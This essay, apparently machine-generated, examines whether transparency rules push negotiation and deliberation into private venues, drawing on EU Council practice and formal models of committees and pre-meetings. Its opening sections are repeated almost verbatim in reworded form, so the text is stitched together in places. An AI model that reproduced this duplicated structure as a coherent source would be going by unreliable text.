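# Do transparency requirements change where negotiation and deliberation happen?

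## What does a transparency requirement open, and what can move?

A transparency requirement is a rule or binding commitment that lets outsiders see a meeting, its records, its votes or the reasons for its decisions. Governments have placed such requirements on legislatures, central banks, regulators and companies, mostly so that citizens can hold decision-makers to account, and some now place them on companies that develop AI. People who know that outsiders will see their discussion may change how they conduct it or move it elsewhere. In 2013, EU agriculture ministers were debating a farm policy reform in public session when the presidency, the member state in the chair, called a break for lunch. It then reopened the session, announced that the ministers had reached a compromise through informal exchanges, and summarized the terms without indicating which countries had given way.

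In *Negotiating with your mouth full*, the political scientist Mareike Kleine retells this episode as an example of displacement. Displacement occurs when substantive discussion moves from the formal meeting, the official session to which the transparency requirement applies, to a less visible setting because the formal meeting became more visible. Ministers ate together before anyone filmed them, so we can't tell from one lunch whether the discussion moved there because of the cameras or would have ended up there anyway.

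### What a rule can open

A transparency rule can open the session itself, so that people can attend or watch a stream. It can require a transcript, which preserves who said what and in what order, or minutes, in which a secretary decides what to keep. It can also cover votes, the documents under discussion, or a statement of the reasons for the decision. An institution may publish documents unprompted or release them only to people who ask, who must first know that the documents exist.

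Transparency requirements can open different things, and readers can learn little from some of them. The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states negotiate EU law, has published its votes on legislation since the early 1990s. But the presidency rarely calls a vote until it is sure of a majority, as Novak explains in *Barriers to Implementing Transparency in EU Institutions*, and ambassadors have usually settled the matter in a closed meeting some weeks earlier. Roughly 80% of legislative acts pass with no votes against and no abstentions, so the voting record shows the outcome but little about who resisted it.

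When a record is published matters as much as what it contains, because citizens can try to influence a debate while they are watching it but not once they are reading the minutes. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, called the moment of publication the "key issue" in an inquiry into legislative talks. She recommended that the institutions publish their opening positions before the talks and, afterwards, the working documents that show those positions alongside the compromise. In *Digital Accountability can re-legitimate Multilateralism*, Cafiero similarly proposes that international organisations protect live negotiations, then publish agendas, non-sensitive minutes and successive drafts within 6–12 months of the end of talks. Under delayed release, a record is published only after a fixed interval, which can last years. Participants then negotiate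 without an audience, but those who worry about their reputations still have some reason to watch their words, because people may read the record later.

Transparency arrangements also differ in who gets access. Naurin, in *Open procedures and public legitimacy*, treats the general public as the observer, which is the usual case. Under confidential oversight, a regulator, auditor or evaluator has access to deliberations and the public does not. The two kinds of access can affect each other. Hillebrandt (2017), in *Transparency as a Platform for Institutional Politics*, found that in struggles over oversight, the public transparency policy of the EU's foreign ministers served sometimes as a bargaining chip and sometimes as an alternative to passing information directly between institutions. Well-connected lobbyists also often learn what happens in closed legislative talks, so talks that are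 secret from the public can still be quite open to them.

Much of the literature uses a distinction that the political theorist Jane Mansbridge drew in 2009 between transparency in process and transparency in rationale. Transparency in process means disclosing how a decision was reached, including who said what and in what order. Transparency in rationale means disclosing the reasons and facts behind the decision, without the discussion that led to it. A transcript falls under process, and a press release explaining a change in interest rates falls under rationale. Minutes can fall under either, depending largely on whether they attach names to arguments.

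Transparency of process and transparency of rationale serve different kinds of accountability. The first lets voters punish a representative for the position she took, while the second lets them judge whether the decision makes sense. Novak points out that transparency of rationale presupposes a fair amount of trust, since readers can check whether the published reasons hold up but not whether those reasons actually persuaded anyone. Her example is the European Central Bank, which chooses what to explain and when, so its disclosures work partly as public relations. But participants whose individual remarks stay private have less to fear from disclosure, and so presumably less reason to move their discussions elsewhere.

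### Why people ask for privacy

In *A Minimalist Definition of Deliberation*, Mansbridge names voting, bargaining and arguing as the ways a democratic society makes decisions. Negotiation is bargaining, in which people trade concessions. For example, one side drops a demand on subsidies if the other drops one on quotas. Deliberation is arguing, in which people change one another's minds by giving reasons. Mansbridge told Harsha in *Jane Mansbridge on Legislative Negotiation* that scholars of deliberation have tended to look down on negotiation because it pits people against each other, while deliberation is supposed to concern the common good. Most real meetings contain some of both, but the arguments for and against privacy are different for each.

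Negotiators often ask for more than they need because they expect to give some of it back. If the audience at home hears the opening demand, each later concession looks like a defeat, and the negotiator may prefer no agreement to a visible retreat. The Council made this argument in the mid-1990s, when The Guardian went to court for access to its documents. It said that its members often have to move from their positions and sometimes abandon their national instructions, and that they would hesitate to do so if the minutes could become public. The Ombudsman worried about a narrower case, in which a negotiator offers a concession during the talks and later withdraws it. Stasavage (2004) formally modelled the choice between public and private bargaining in *Open-door or closed-door*.

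The argument for private deliberation is that people need to be able to suggest ideas they may soon drop, or admit that an opponent has a point. The European Council, the summit of EU heads of state or government, refused one request for documents, saying that members would be more reluctant to voice views and make suggestions if their preliminary opinions came out. Several theorists Kleine reviews add that speakers in public address their own national audiences instead of each other, which hardens their positions.

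The EU courts and the Ombudsman have answered these arguments by saying that citizens are perfectly able to understand a change of position. In 2011 the EU's General Court also held that the Council had not shown convincingly how publishing a document would damage trust between its members. Novak prefers not to rest the answer on what citizens can understand, because nobody knows, and because a single published document that caused outrage would let advocates of secrecy revive their argument.

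She makes another observation that seems to me more damaging to the case for privacy in negotiation.

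## What does a transparency requirement open, and what can move?

A transparency requirement is a rule or binding commitment that lets outsiders see a meeting, its records, its votes or the reasons for its decisions. Governments have placed such requirements on legislatures, central banks, regulators and companies, mostly so that citizens can hold decision-makers to account. Some now place them on companies that develop AI. People who know that outsiders will see their discussion may conduct it differently or move it elsewhere. In 2013, for example, European Union agriculture ministers were debating farm policy reform in a public session when the presidency, the member state chairing the meeting, stopped for lunch. After lunch it reopened the session, announced that the ministers had reached a compromise through informal exchanges, and summarized the terms without indicating which countries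 had made concessions.

*Negotiating with your mouth full*, by the political scientist Mareike Kleine, retells this episode in a study of displacement. Displacement occurs when substantive discussion moves from a formal meeting (the official session to which the transparency requirement applies) to a less visible setting because the formal meeting became more visible. That cause is hard to establish. Ministers ate together before anyone filmed their meetings, so one lunch cannot show whether the discussion moved there because of the cameras or would have happened there anyway.

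### What a rule can open

A transparency rule can open the session itself, so that people can attend or watch a stream. It can require a transcript, which preserves who said what and in what order, or minutes, in which a secretary decides what to keep. It can also cover votes, the documents under discussion, or a statement of the reasons for the decision. An institution may publish documents unprompted or release them only to people who ask, who must first know that the documents exist.

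Readers can learn little from some of these records. The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states negotiate EU law, has published its votes on legislation since the early 1990s. But Novak explains in *Barriers to Implementing Transparency in EU Institutions* that the presidency rarely calls a vote until it is sure of a majority. Ambassadors have usually settled the matter in a closed meeting some weeks before. Roughly 80% of legislative acts pass with no votes against and no abstentions, so citizens can learn the outcome from the voting record but not much about who resisted it.

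When a record is published matters as much as what it contains. Citizens who watch a debate can still try to influence it, while those who read the minutes afterwards can only learn what happened. In an inquiry into legislative talks, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, called the moment of publication the "key issue". She recommended that the institutions publish their opening positions before the talks and, after them, the working documents that compare those positions with the compromise. Cafiero's *Digital Accountability can re-legitimate Multilateralism* proposes something similar for multilateral organisations, which would protect live negotiations, then publish agendas, non-sensitive minutes and successive drafts within 6–12 months of the end of talks. Delayed release, the publication of a record only after a fixed interval, can also mean a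 wait of years. It removes the live audience, but participants who worry about their reputations still have some reason to speak carefully, because people can read the record later.

Transparency requirements also differ in who gets access. Usually it is the general public, as in Naurin's *Open procedures and public legitimacy*. Under confidential oversight, a regulator, auditor or evaluator has access to deliberations and the public does not. In practice, public access and oversight can become entangled. Hillebrandt (2017), in *Transparency as a Platform for Institutional Politics*, found that in struggles over oversight, the transparency policy of the EU's foreign ministers served sometimes as a bargaining chip and sometimes as an alternative to information passed between institutions. Closed talks also don't exclude everyone equally. Novak cites legal scholars who complain that the most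 powerful interest groups can find out what happens in closed legislative talks while ordinary citizens cannot.

Much of the literature classifies disclosures using a distinction that the political theorist Jane Mansbridge drew in 2009. Transparency in process means disclosing how people reached a decision, including who said what and in what order. Transparency in rationale means disclosing the reasons and facts behind the decision, without the discussion that led to it. A transcript provides transparency in process, while a press release explaining a change in interest rates provides transparency in rationale. Minutes can provide either, depending largely on whether they attach names to arguments.

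Transparency in process lets voters punish a representative for the position she took, while transparency in rationale lets them judge whether the decision makes sense. Novak points out that the latter requires a fair amount of trust. Readers can check whether the published reasons hold up, but not whether those reasons actually persuaded anyone. One of her examples is the European Central Bank, which chooses what to explain and when, so its disclosures are partly public relations. But participants whose individual remarks stay private have less to fear from disclosure, and so presumably less reason to move their discussions elsewhere.

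### Why people ask for privacy

In *A Minimalist Definition of Deliberation*, Mansbridge names voting, bargaining and arguing as the ways a democratic society makes decisions. Negotiation is bargaining, in which people trade concessions. For example, one side drops a demand on subsidies if the other drops one on quotas. Deliberation is arguing, in which people change one another's minds by giving reasons. In an interview with Harsha, *Jane Mansbridge on Legislative Negotiation*, she said that scholars of deliberation have tended to look down on negotiation because it pits people against each other, whereas deliberation should concern the common good. Most meetings contain some of each, but the arguments for and against privacy differ between the two.

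Negotiators commonly ask for more than they need because they expect to give some of it back. The argument is that if the audience at home hears the opening demand, each later concession looks like a defeat, and the negotiator may prefer no agreement to a visible retreat. The Council made a similar argument in the mid-1990s, when The Guardian went to court for access to its documents. It said that its members often have to move from their positions and sometimes abandon their national instructions, and that the prospect of published minutes would jeopardise this. The Ombudsman worried about a narrower case, in which a negotiator offers a concession during the talks and later withdraws it. Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door*, formally modelled the choice between public and private bargaining.

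The argument about deliberation is that people need to be able to float ideas they may soon drop, or admit that an opponent has a point. The European Council, the summit of EU heads of state or government, refused one request for documents because, it said, disclosing members' preliminary opinions would make them more reluctant to voice views and make suggestions. Several theorists whose work Kleine reviews add that politicians in public address their own national audiences instead of each other, which hardens their positions.

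The EU courts and the Ombudsman have replied that citizens can understand a change of position. In 2011 the EU's General Court also held that the Council had not shown convincingly how publishing a document would damage trust between its members. Novak would rather not rely on what citizens can understand, because nobody has established it and a single published document that caused outrage would give advocates of secrecy their argument back.

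She also observes that negotiators are not frank behind closed doors, which is a stronger objection to privacy in negotiation. In the Council, delegations strategically conceal their real interests from one another, and the presidency struggles to find out what anyone would settle for. Privacy may still help them back down without embarrassment, but that is a smaller benefit than the "open exchange" that institutions cite when they refuse access. Arguably, an audience even helps deliberation. The political theorist Jon Elster wrote of a "civilising force of hypocrisy": speakers who must appear public-spirited drop their purely selfish arguments, whatever they privately want. LSE's *The trade-off between transparency and efficiency in EU decision-making* describes how a Council presidency can use publicity for this purpose.

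There is little evidence on whether secrecy produces better or faster decisions. In *Integration without transparency*, Hillebrandt and Novak (2016) knew of no systematic study that had tested it. Later, in *Analysing the trade-off between transparency and efficiency in the Council*, Novak and Hillebrandt examined the Council's replies to requests for documents, interviewed its members, and rejected the idea that more openness always means less efficiency. But ministers who think they cannot bargain in public may look for somewhere else to do it, whether or not they are right.

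### Four responses to being watched

When outsiders can observe them, people may move their discussions elsewhere, but they may also prepare better. Under this discipline effect, members read the papers, check their facts and bring arguments that will survive scrutiny. A Council presidency can exploit the effect by opening a debate to deter a delegation from objecting without a strong argument, although outsiders cannot easily tell whether this filters out bad objections or just silences nervous delegations.

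People may also stay in the observed meeting but behave differently. Some posture, taking a harder or more popular position because an audience is watching, which tends to make disagreement look larger than it is. Under the conformity effect, observation reduces dissent or independent judgement, so disagreement looks smaller. Which effect appears presumably depends on what the audience rewards. In an essay for La Vie des idées, Novak reports from her interviews that Council members in the minority conceal their dissent, and that the policy of openness has reinforced this habit. A vote against a law that will pass anyway attracts journalists, who are likely to present it as a failure.

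Under displacement, discussion moves to a corridor, a meal, a smaller committee or a pre-meeting (an unofficial gathering where members settle a matter before the formal meeting ratifies it). The discussion itself may be unharmed, but outsiders can no longer see it. They may not notice the change, because the formal meeting still takes place and produces a record.

Finally, the same people can hold the same discussion in the same room and write less of it down. EU institutions have warned of this when refusing access to documents, saying that officials would stop leaving a paper trail. Something similar happened after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2013 against the Council's practice of blacking out the names of member states in legislative documents. Hillebrandt and Novak report that the Council agreed shortly afterwards to go on recording names only where this would be "deemed appropriate".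 Member states also circulate "non-papers", informal documents without a registration number. Reduced record-keeping often accompanies displacement, because nobody takes minutes at informal meetings such as lunches. But it also deprives later readers, including the institution's own staff, of information that might have survived in somebody's notes if the discussion had only moved to another room.

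### How to tell whether a discussion has moved

Informal talks alone do not prove that transparency requirements displace negotiation. The European Council has worked informally and out of public view from the outset. Its dinners show that heads of government like to talk in private, but they cannot show that openness drove the leaders there, because the meeting they were supposedly avoiding had not been opened to the public.

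*The surprising effects of transparency on the EU legislative process* (Novak 2014) distinguishes four responses to transparency rules. Officials may comply with the rules, evade them, ignore them, or "convert" them, which means following the letter of a rule while turning it to their own advantage, for instance by casting a public vote that does not match the position they took in private. Evading and ignoring can look identical on any given day, with a dull public session and a lively private one. Only a comparison over time can show whether officials changed their behaviour because of the rule, which would be evasion, or carried on as before.

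Showing that a transparency requirement displaced negotiation or deliberation therefore takes more than showing that a back room exists. Four tests help, and Kleine's research design already contains most of their logic.

- Closed activity rises after the opening. This requires a baseline from before the rule, and the start date is often blurry, because institutions may adopt a rule in one year and apply it gradually over several. A rise in recorded informal meetings can also be a rise in recording.
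- The closed activity concerns sensitive matters. If ministers take more breaks simply because their meetings have become longer, they should talk over lunch about nothing in particular. A concentration of contested topics is harder to explain by hunger.
- The formal meeting loses substance. Members read out prepared statements, ask fewer questions, or ratify texts that they no longer discuss. Without this sign, the private talks may be an addition to the public ones, and nothing has moved.
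- Other causes do not explain the change. New members make a meeting more crowded and less intimate, a crisis creates more to discuss, and either can push people into smaller groups with no help from a transparency requirement. A similar body that stayed closed over the same period makes a useful comparison, where one exists.

The first test is the easiest to pass and the least informative on its own. The third is often the hardest to apply, because a researcher has to know what people said in a meeting before it was opened. Interviews can fill some of the gap, but officials who dislike a transparency rule have a reason to say it backfired. This may be why the claim that publicity pushes EU ministers behind closed doors had, in Novak's account, become conventional wisdom with little empirical research behind it. A decade later, Kleine (2024) wrote that scholars still rarely measure transparency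 in international negotiations directly.

A case can look convincing on the other tests and still fail the fourth. Since the Lisbon Treaty of 2009, the European Parliament and the Council have had to agree on the text of most EU laws, and they usually negotiate it with the European Commission in closed three-way meetings called trilogues. Between 2009 and 2014, about 85% of laws under this procedure passed at first reading, generally on the basis of trilogues. Closed forums multiplied in the same years that the Council's sessions became more public, and the subjects were among the most sensitive in EU legislation, which is consistent with displacement. But because both institutions must approve the same text, they would have needed somewhere to negotiate it even if the Council's sessions had stayed closed.

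## Why would people speak differently, or meet elsewhere, once they can be observed?

A negotiator in an open meeting has to reach agreement with the people across the table while impressing the people who will later re-elect, promote or hire her. Economists call her wish to impress them "career concerns", and most formal work on transparency starts from it. The models' conclusions differ largely because they rest on different assumptions about what the audience wants to know. Voters may want to know whether their representative is on their side, an employer whether she can bargain, and readers of a transcript whether she understands the subject.

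### Showing loyalty and toughness

Stasavage used the bargaining model in *Open-door or closed-door* to derive four hypotheses about when open-door bargaining does more good than harm and which participants would prefer it. He found support for the hypotheses in eighteenth-century disputes over publicity in national parliaments and in the more recent dispute over the Council.

Stasavage's related work on committees gives the simplest explanation of why a representative would posture. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) describes a version in which committee members want the people they represent to think them unbiased. When those people can see who proposed what, a representative may propose the policy they like best, even if she has private reasons to think another would serve them better. According to *Is Transparency to no avail?* (Swank and Visser, 2007), Stasavage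 also found that this incentive is weaker in a closed meeting.

Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose voters think that 70% of representatives are loyal and that 30% secretly favour the other side. In 30% of cases, a loyal representative learns that a compromise would be better for the voters than the policy they originally wanted. A disloyal one always proposes the compromise. If all representatives propose what they really want, loyal ones make 21 of every 51 compromise proposals, so a voter who sees a representative propose the compromise should put the chance that she is loyal at only 41%. A representative who holds out for the voters' favourite policy is certainly loyal. A loyal representative who knows that the compromise is better therefore has a strong reason to keep quiet about it, even though the voters' suspicion is reasonable on the evidence they have. Behind closed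 doors, voters would see the decision but not who proposed it, so proposing the compromise would do less harm to her reputation.

Negotiators may also posture to look skilled. Fingleton and Raith (2005) modelled a buyer and a seller who each send an agent to bargain without knowing whether that agent is skilled. Skilled agents can find out the other side's reservation price (the worst price it would accept) and use it when they bid. Unskilled agents can't, so they mix aggressive and soft bids to try to pass for skilled.

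Each principal sees only the outcome of closed talks but every bid in open ones, so open talks give a low-skill agent more chances to influence what she thinks of him. In *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, an earlier version of the model, low-skill agents bargain more aggressively when talks are open. This makes delay or disagreement more likely, so closed talks are more efficient. The result depends on the principal being uncertain about her agent's skill. If she already knew how good he was, she would learn nothing about him from a tough bid, and he would have no reputational reason to make one.

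An audience that watches a negotiation live can act on what it sees. In *Open- versus closed-door negotiations* (1994), Perry and Samuelson modelled an agent who bargains on behalf of a constituency. With closed doors, the constituents can only approve or reject the final agreement. With open doors, they can also end the talks partway through, after one side has refused the other's offer. A "learning effect" makes refusal more attractive to the opponent, but a "termination effect" makes it less attractive, because the constituents may walk away. The termination effect is larger, so the opponent refuses less often and the agent can bargain more aggressively.

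Another explanation for hard bargaining in public is that the agent's constituents can end the talks. This is less worrying for them, because her toughness reflects a real constraint and isn't a pretense. Delayed release would remove this leverage, since constituents can't halt talks that are already over, but the agent would still have an incentive to posture for the sake of her reputation.

### Saying what an able person would say

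A negotiator can often tell what her audience wants to hear, but an expert's audience wants the truth and can't recognise it. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes between observing an expert's action and observing its consequence. An observer who sees only the action may judge it by what an able expert would probably have done, and the expert may then do that instead of following his own evidence.

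Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of dams have a hidden flaw, and a regulator asks an adviser whether a particular dam has one. Half of all advisers are able and always judge correctly, while the other half judge correctly 60% of the time. No adviser knows which kind he is. An adviser whose analysis points to a flaw should put the chance of one at 63%, up from 30%, so the regulator badly needs to hear from him.

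But able advisers report flaws in only 30% of cases, while weaker ones, who raise more false alarms, report them in 46%. If the regulator assumes that reports are honest and never finds out whether the dam was flawed, a report of a flaw should lower her estimate of the chance that the adviser is able from 50% to 39%. A report that the dam is sound would raise it to 56%, so an adviser who cares enough about his reputation will call the dam sound.

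If the regulator later inspects the dam and learns the truth, the adviser's incentive reverses. If he calls the dam sound, there is a 63% chance that the inspection will prove him wrong, which would show that he is a weak adviser because only weak advisers are ever wrong.

The conformist behaviour in *The wrong kind of transparency* leads to a worse decision for the principal and makes it harder for her to tell able experts from weak ones, since they all say what an able expert would most likely say. This matters for open meetings because a transcript or voting record shows actions, but their consequences may not appear for years, and readers may never agree on what they were.

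Letting outsiders observe the consequences of a decision can also backfire when some mistakes do more harm than others, as Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency*. An expert who expects outsiders to check the outcome wants to be right as often as possible. If he thinks a dam has a 30% chance of a flaw, he will call it sound because that is more likely to be right, even though that risk of a burst dam would justify repairs.

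In a committee, the audience can also judge members by comparing them. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (the committee that sets US interest rates), review how career concerns affect such experts. Experts who are unsure of their own ability tend to conform, because each wants to avoid being the only one who was wrong. Those who know how good they are may do the opposite, particularly if they know their information is poor, since they can take an unexpected position to seem clever. Being observed generally strengthens whichever tendency is already there.

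Hansen and colleagues cite a 2007 model by Visser and Swank for conformity in committees and a 2007 model by Gilat Levy for contrarian behaviour. The models differ in whether members know their own ability and in what disagreement implies. In the version of Levy's model that Swank and colleagues describe, each member evaluates a different dimension of the decision, so two able members can easily disagree, as an engineer and an accountant might about a bridge. In Visser and Swank's model, all members have the same expertise, so competent members should see the question the same way, and a public disagreement suggests that somebody is incompetent.

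Opening the meeting therefore has different effects in the two models. In Levy's, as Swank and Visser summarise it, members of a closed committee whose information is largely independent lean towards the conventional decision, because that outcome hides how each of them voted. Opening the meeting reveals their votes and so removes this bias. If their information is strongly correlated, the closed committee leans towards the unconventional decision instead. In Visser and Swank's model, members have a reason to conceal their disagreements from outsiders, and an open meeting prevents this unless they can coordinate beforehand.

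The order of speaking also matters. If members speak one after another, a member who hears three colleagues agree can abandon her own view and join them, which is known as herding. Swank and colleagues assume that members arrive with prepared statements and so in effect speak simultaneously. This assumption rules out herding in the open meeting, because members prepare their statements without knowing what the others will say, but it also gives them a reason to find out beforehand.

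### Working harder and arguing better

The same career concerns can produce the discipline effect. If outsiders can see a member's contribution more clearly, good preparation does more for her reputation. Hansen and colleagues take the standard condition for effort from a model by Bengt Holmström:

$$g'(a_t^*)=\sum_{s=1}^{\infty}\beta^s\,\frac{h_\varepsilon}{h_t+s\,h_\varepsilon}$$

Here $a_t^*$ is the effort a person chooses in period $t$, and $g$ is the cost of effort. The left-hand side, $g'(a_t^*)$, is the cost of a little more effort. This cost rises with effort, so she works harder when the right-hand side is larger. The sum runs over future periods, where $s$ is the number of periods ahead, and the discount factor $\beta$ sets how much she values later periods relative to earlier ones. The term $h_t$ is the precision of what the audience already knows about her ability, which increases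 over her career. The term $h_\varepsilon$ is the precision of what her output reveals, which is low when luck or noise obscures her contribution.

Hansen and colleagues interpret transparency as an increase in $h_\varepsilon$, and effort as time spent studying the economy before a meeting. If a new rule doubles $h_\varepsilon$ from 1 to 2, the first term of the sum, ignoring $\beta$, rises from 0.50 to 0.67 for a newcomer with $h_t=1$ and from 0.09 to 0.17 for a veteran with $h_t=10$. The newcomer's incentive grows by about twice as much because the audience already has a firm opinion of the veteran.

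The newcomer's increase is larger in absolute terms, but the veteran's is larger as a percentage. Even in absolute terms, newcomers respond more only if they discount the future heavily enough and the audience knows at least something about them. If the audience knows nothing about someone ($h_t=0$), the first term equals 1 whatever $h_\varepsilon$ is, so doubling $h_\varepsilon$ doesn't change it. The later terms also favour the veteran, whose reputation changes more slowly. With the numbers above, the newcomer's advantage over the whole sum disappears when $\beta$ reaches about 0.9. These qualifications affect how to read the comparison by Hansen and colleagues, who use experience to separate career concerns from everything else that changed at the Federal Reserve.

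More effort doesn't necessarily improve deliberation. A member who has spent a week on a statement arrives with better facts, but she may also be less willing to abandon it when a colleague makes a good point. Hansen and colleagues argue that the gain in information and the loss from conformity can occur together, but the model doesn't show which is larger.

When Elster's "civilising force of hypocrisy" leads a speaker to give public-spirited reasons, his opponents can also hold him to those reasons. A minister who wants subsidies for the large farms in his region may argue on camera that the subsidies protect the countryside, and other ministers can then ask why farms that damage it should receive them. In private, he could offer to trade votes instead.

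An argument can sound public-spirited and still be bad. Elster's mechanism requires an audience that penalises naked self-interest, but the same audience may also reward flattery, slogans and promises that every speaker in the room knows to be unworkable. A speaker in a private meeting has less need to appear unselfish, but she has to persuade colleagues who know the subject, and a slogan is unlikely to persuade them. The effect of an audience therefore depends mainly on whether it can recognise a poor argument for a public-spirited position, which probably varies by subject. Farm ministers' voters may be able to tell whether a subsidy goes to large farms, while few members of the public can evaluate a technical forecast.

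Disclosing only reasons doesn't avoid these incentives entirely. Swank and Visser cite a 2007 model by Patacconi in which politicians who must publish the information behind their decisions manipulate it to help them get re-elected. They also cite Gersbach and Hahn, who found that transparency improves the selection of delegates over time and brings their interests closer to those of their constituents. Open meetings could therefore lead to better delegates over time, even if they make discussions worse at first.

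### Why members meet beforehand

All of these models cover only what participants do in the meeting itself. As far as Swank and colleagues knew, they were the first to explore the idea that transparency gives participants a reason to hold a pre-meeting. They had the Federal Reserve in mind, so their three-person committee has two Governors, who work in the same city, and one regional President, who works elsewhere.

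The committee's three members decide whether to change a policy, and all start out sceptical of the change. Each member forms a private view of whether the change would work. Competent members are always right and incompetent ones are guessing, but nobody knows which kind she is. Members want to make the right decision and want the public to think them competent. The public can't observe whether the decision was right, so it has to judge them by whether they agree.

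If half of all potential members are competent, the formulas imply that the public's estimate of each member's chance of being competent rises from 50% to 64% when all three make the same statement. When one member disagrees with the other two, the estimate falls to 17% for the dissenter and stays at 50% for the others.

Without a pre-meeting, the open meeting works well. Each member's own view is her best guide to what the others will say, so she is most likely to agree with them if she tells the truth. Once everyone has spoken, their reputations no longer depend on the decision, so they have no reason to vote for the wrong one. Citizens would want such a meeting because it gives them the best available decision and also shows them who held which view.

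Members also have a clear reason to try to avoid it. Suppose the two Governors hold opposite views. If they say so in the meeting, each has a 50% chance that the President will side with the other and leave her as the lone dissenter, so her expected reputation is 33%. If they talk beforehand and agree on a common statement, neither can be the lone dissenter, and each one's expected reputation rises to 57%. This assumes that the public doesn't suspect a pre-meeting. If it does, it discounts their agreement, but they still have disagreements to hide. If they turn out to hold the same view, they lose nothing by talking beforehand.

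The public's loss depends on who attends the pre-meeting. If all three members take part, the whole discussion moves there and the formal meeting shows only unanimous support for the result. The outcome is then the same as in a closed meeting, so openness has achieved nothing. The closed meeting is itself biased towards change if change is justified only when all three members favour it. The public will infer from a change that all three agreed, while keeping the old policy could mean either agreement or disagreement. With half of all potential members competent, adopting the change gives each member a reputation of 64%, against 46% for keeping the old policy. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes adopt the change when only two of them believe in it.

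If the Governors meet without the President, the public can at least compare their joint statement with his, so accountability improves somewhat. But the Governors settle their position without hearing what he knows. Suppose a policy change is right whenever two of the three members favour it, and the Governors disagree. The President's view should then decide. If the Governors care enough about their reputations to meet beforehand, they will usually both support the old policy whatever he thinks, and under majority rule he can't outvote them. Swank and colleagues conclude that an open meeting is typically worse for the public when only some members meet beforehand than a closed meeting that everyone attends.

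The case for openness is stronger in Swank and Visser's later model. It allows for a larger committee whose members differ in how much they care about their reputations, and it assumes that everyone attends the pre-meeting. The members agree there on a decision and on a united front, which they must maintain in the formal meeting. The pre-meeting has no voting rule, so seniority, rhetoric or the power to harm a colleague elsewhere may determine the deal. This makes the result less predictable than that of a closed formal meeting.

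Members also have to keep to the deal in the public session. The member most likely to break it is the one who cares least about her reputation, because breaking ranks reveals disagreement and makes the whole committee look worse. She will do so only if it would stop a bad decision. A lone vote against the change can stop it only when the rules require unanimity, but an objection during the discussion can work under other voting rules too. Once she has said publicly that the change is a mistake, the committee no longer looks united, and her colleagues lose much of the reputation they hoped to gain from agreeing. Some of them may have supported the change only for that reason, and they can now vote against it.

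A deal to adopt the change therefore holds if the decisive voter would still support the change after a colleague objected, or if no member dislikes the change enough to object, even knowing that the objection would succeed. In a five-member committee under majority rule, the decisive voter is the member with the median concern for reputation. Deals to keep the old policy need neither condition, because a member who wanted the change for the sake of her reputation would destroy that benefit by dissenting.

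Swank and Visser illustrate this with a committee of 100 members considering a policy change that is justified only if all 100 favour it. Suppose the members agree to support the change if at least 96 of them favour it. If a member objects publicly and the committee then rejects the change, the public learns that nearly all the members agreed with one another, which isn't very embarrassing. If the committee instead presented a united front for the old policy, the public would learn only that fewer than 96 members favoured the change, which could conceal wide disagreement. Members may therefore abandon a bad deal once somebody has publicly objected to it, although they would have kept the same deal behind closed doors.

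This explains why *Is Transparency To No Avail?* (Swank and Visser 2013), the published version, concludes that openness does not improve accountability but might improve the decision. In equilibrium nobody objects, so the public record shows only unanimity and citizens can't tell who resisted. But the possibility of an objection has already ruled out some of the worst deals, a benefit that doesn't appear in the transcript.

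A member who expects a bad deal could also skip the pre-meeting, but she would usually gain little. She wouldn't learn the others' views, so she couldn't know whether there was anything to oppose. The others would also infer from her absence that she was probably against the change. In some cases they would then distort the decision even more, because the public would identify her as the dissenter and think better of everyone else.

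When the public can eventually see whether a decision was right, members have a different reason to pre-meet, because they want to make accurate predictions and hearing one another's views beforehand helps. But once they know each other's views, some may want to predict success and vote for the change, while others think the evidence is still too weak to act on. Expecting this conflict can put members off pre-meeting, which makes it easier to sustain an open meeting without one. Deliberation about tunnels, ports or school curricula, whose results take years to appear, should therefore be more likely to move into a pre-meeting than deliberation about decisions that the public can soon check.

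Both pre-meeting models simplify by assuming that members agree on goals, disagree only about facts and the value of a reputation, and share their information honestly in the pre-meeting. Swank and Visser suspect that members who can't trust each other would form several pre-meetings of like-minded people, which would hide even more of the discussion from outsiders and some of it from other members.

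### When moving is worth the trouble

In the 2006 model, meeting beforehand places no burden on the Governors. Real participants may have to travel, find time, exclude colleagues or risk breaking a rule. The following illustration, again with invented numbers, adds such a burden and applies to bargaining as well as expert committees.

Suppose a deal is worth $G=6$ to the negotiators, but reaching it requires a concession that lowers their payoff by $C=10$ if their audience sees it. The audience sees the concession with probability 1 in an open meeting and 0.2 in a closed one, where somebody may still leak it. The negotiators can also use an informal venue, which is as private as a closed meeting but lowers their payoff by a further $k=1$.

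Before the formal meeting opens to observers, an agreement there yields $6-0.2\times10=4$ and one in the informal venue yields $6-0.2\times10-1=3$, so the negotiators stay in the formal meeting. After the opening, an agreement in the formal meeting yields $6-10=-4$, while one in the informal venue still yields 3, so the negotiators move their talks there.

| After the meeting opens | Open formal meeting | Informal venue | Result |
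|---|---:|---:|---|
| Visible concession costs 10, venue costs 1 | −4 | 3 | Talks move |
| Visible concession costs 1, venue costs 1 | 5 | 4.8 | Talks stay |
| Visible concession costs 10, venue costs 5 | −4 | −1 | No deal |

More generally, the talks move if the informal venue reduces the negotiators' expected embarrassment by more than its added disadvantage, $0.8C>k$, and the deal is still worth making there. With $k=1$, both conditions hold when $C$ is between 1.25 and 25. If $C$ is smaller, they stay where they can be observed, and if it is larger, even a 20% chance of a leak makes the deal not worth making.

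The row with no deal shows the risk of trying to prevent displacement by making informal meetings more difficult. The talks would not move, but the negotiators would lose an agreement they could have reached before meetings were opened to observers. This loss is not necessarily bad for the public, because $G$ measures what the deal is worth to the negotiators, and a deal they would abandon as soon as anyone saw it may well be a bad one.

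Displacement is most likely when the audience can punish individuals for what they say. The threat of punishment makes $C$ large in the illustration and makes disagreement risky in the committee models. Withholding names reduces the threat, though the audience can still think badly of a divided committee. An audience that doesn't care about the subject poses little threat even if it sees everything.

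Participants also need an easy way to talk unobserved. People who share a building or regularly eat together already have one, whereas members scattered across a country have to arrange calls or travel. Swank and colleagues use this difference to explain a pre-meeting that includes the Governors but not the President. They thought this explanation more plausible than one in which Governors care more about their reputations.

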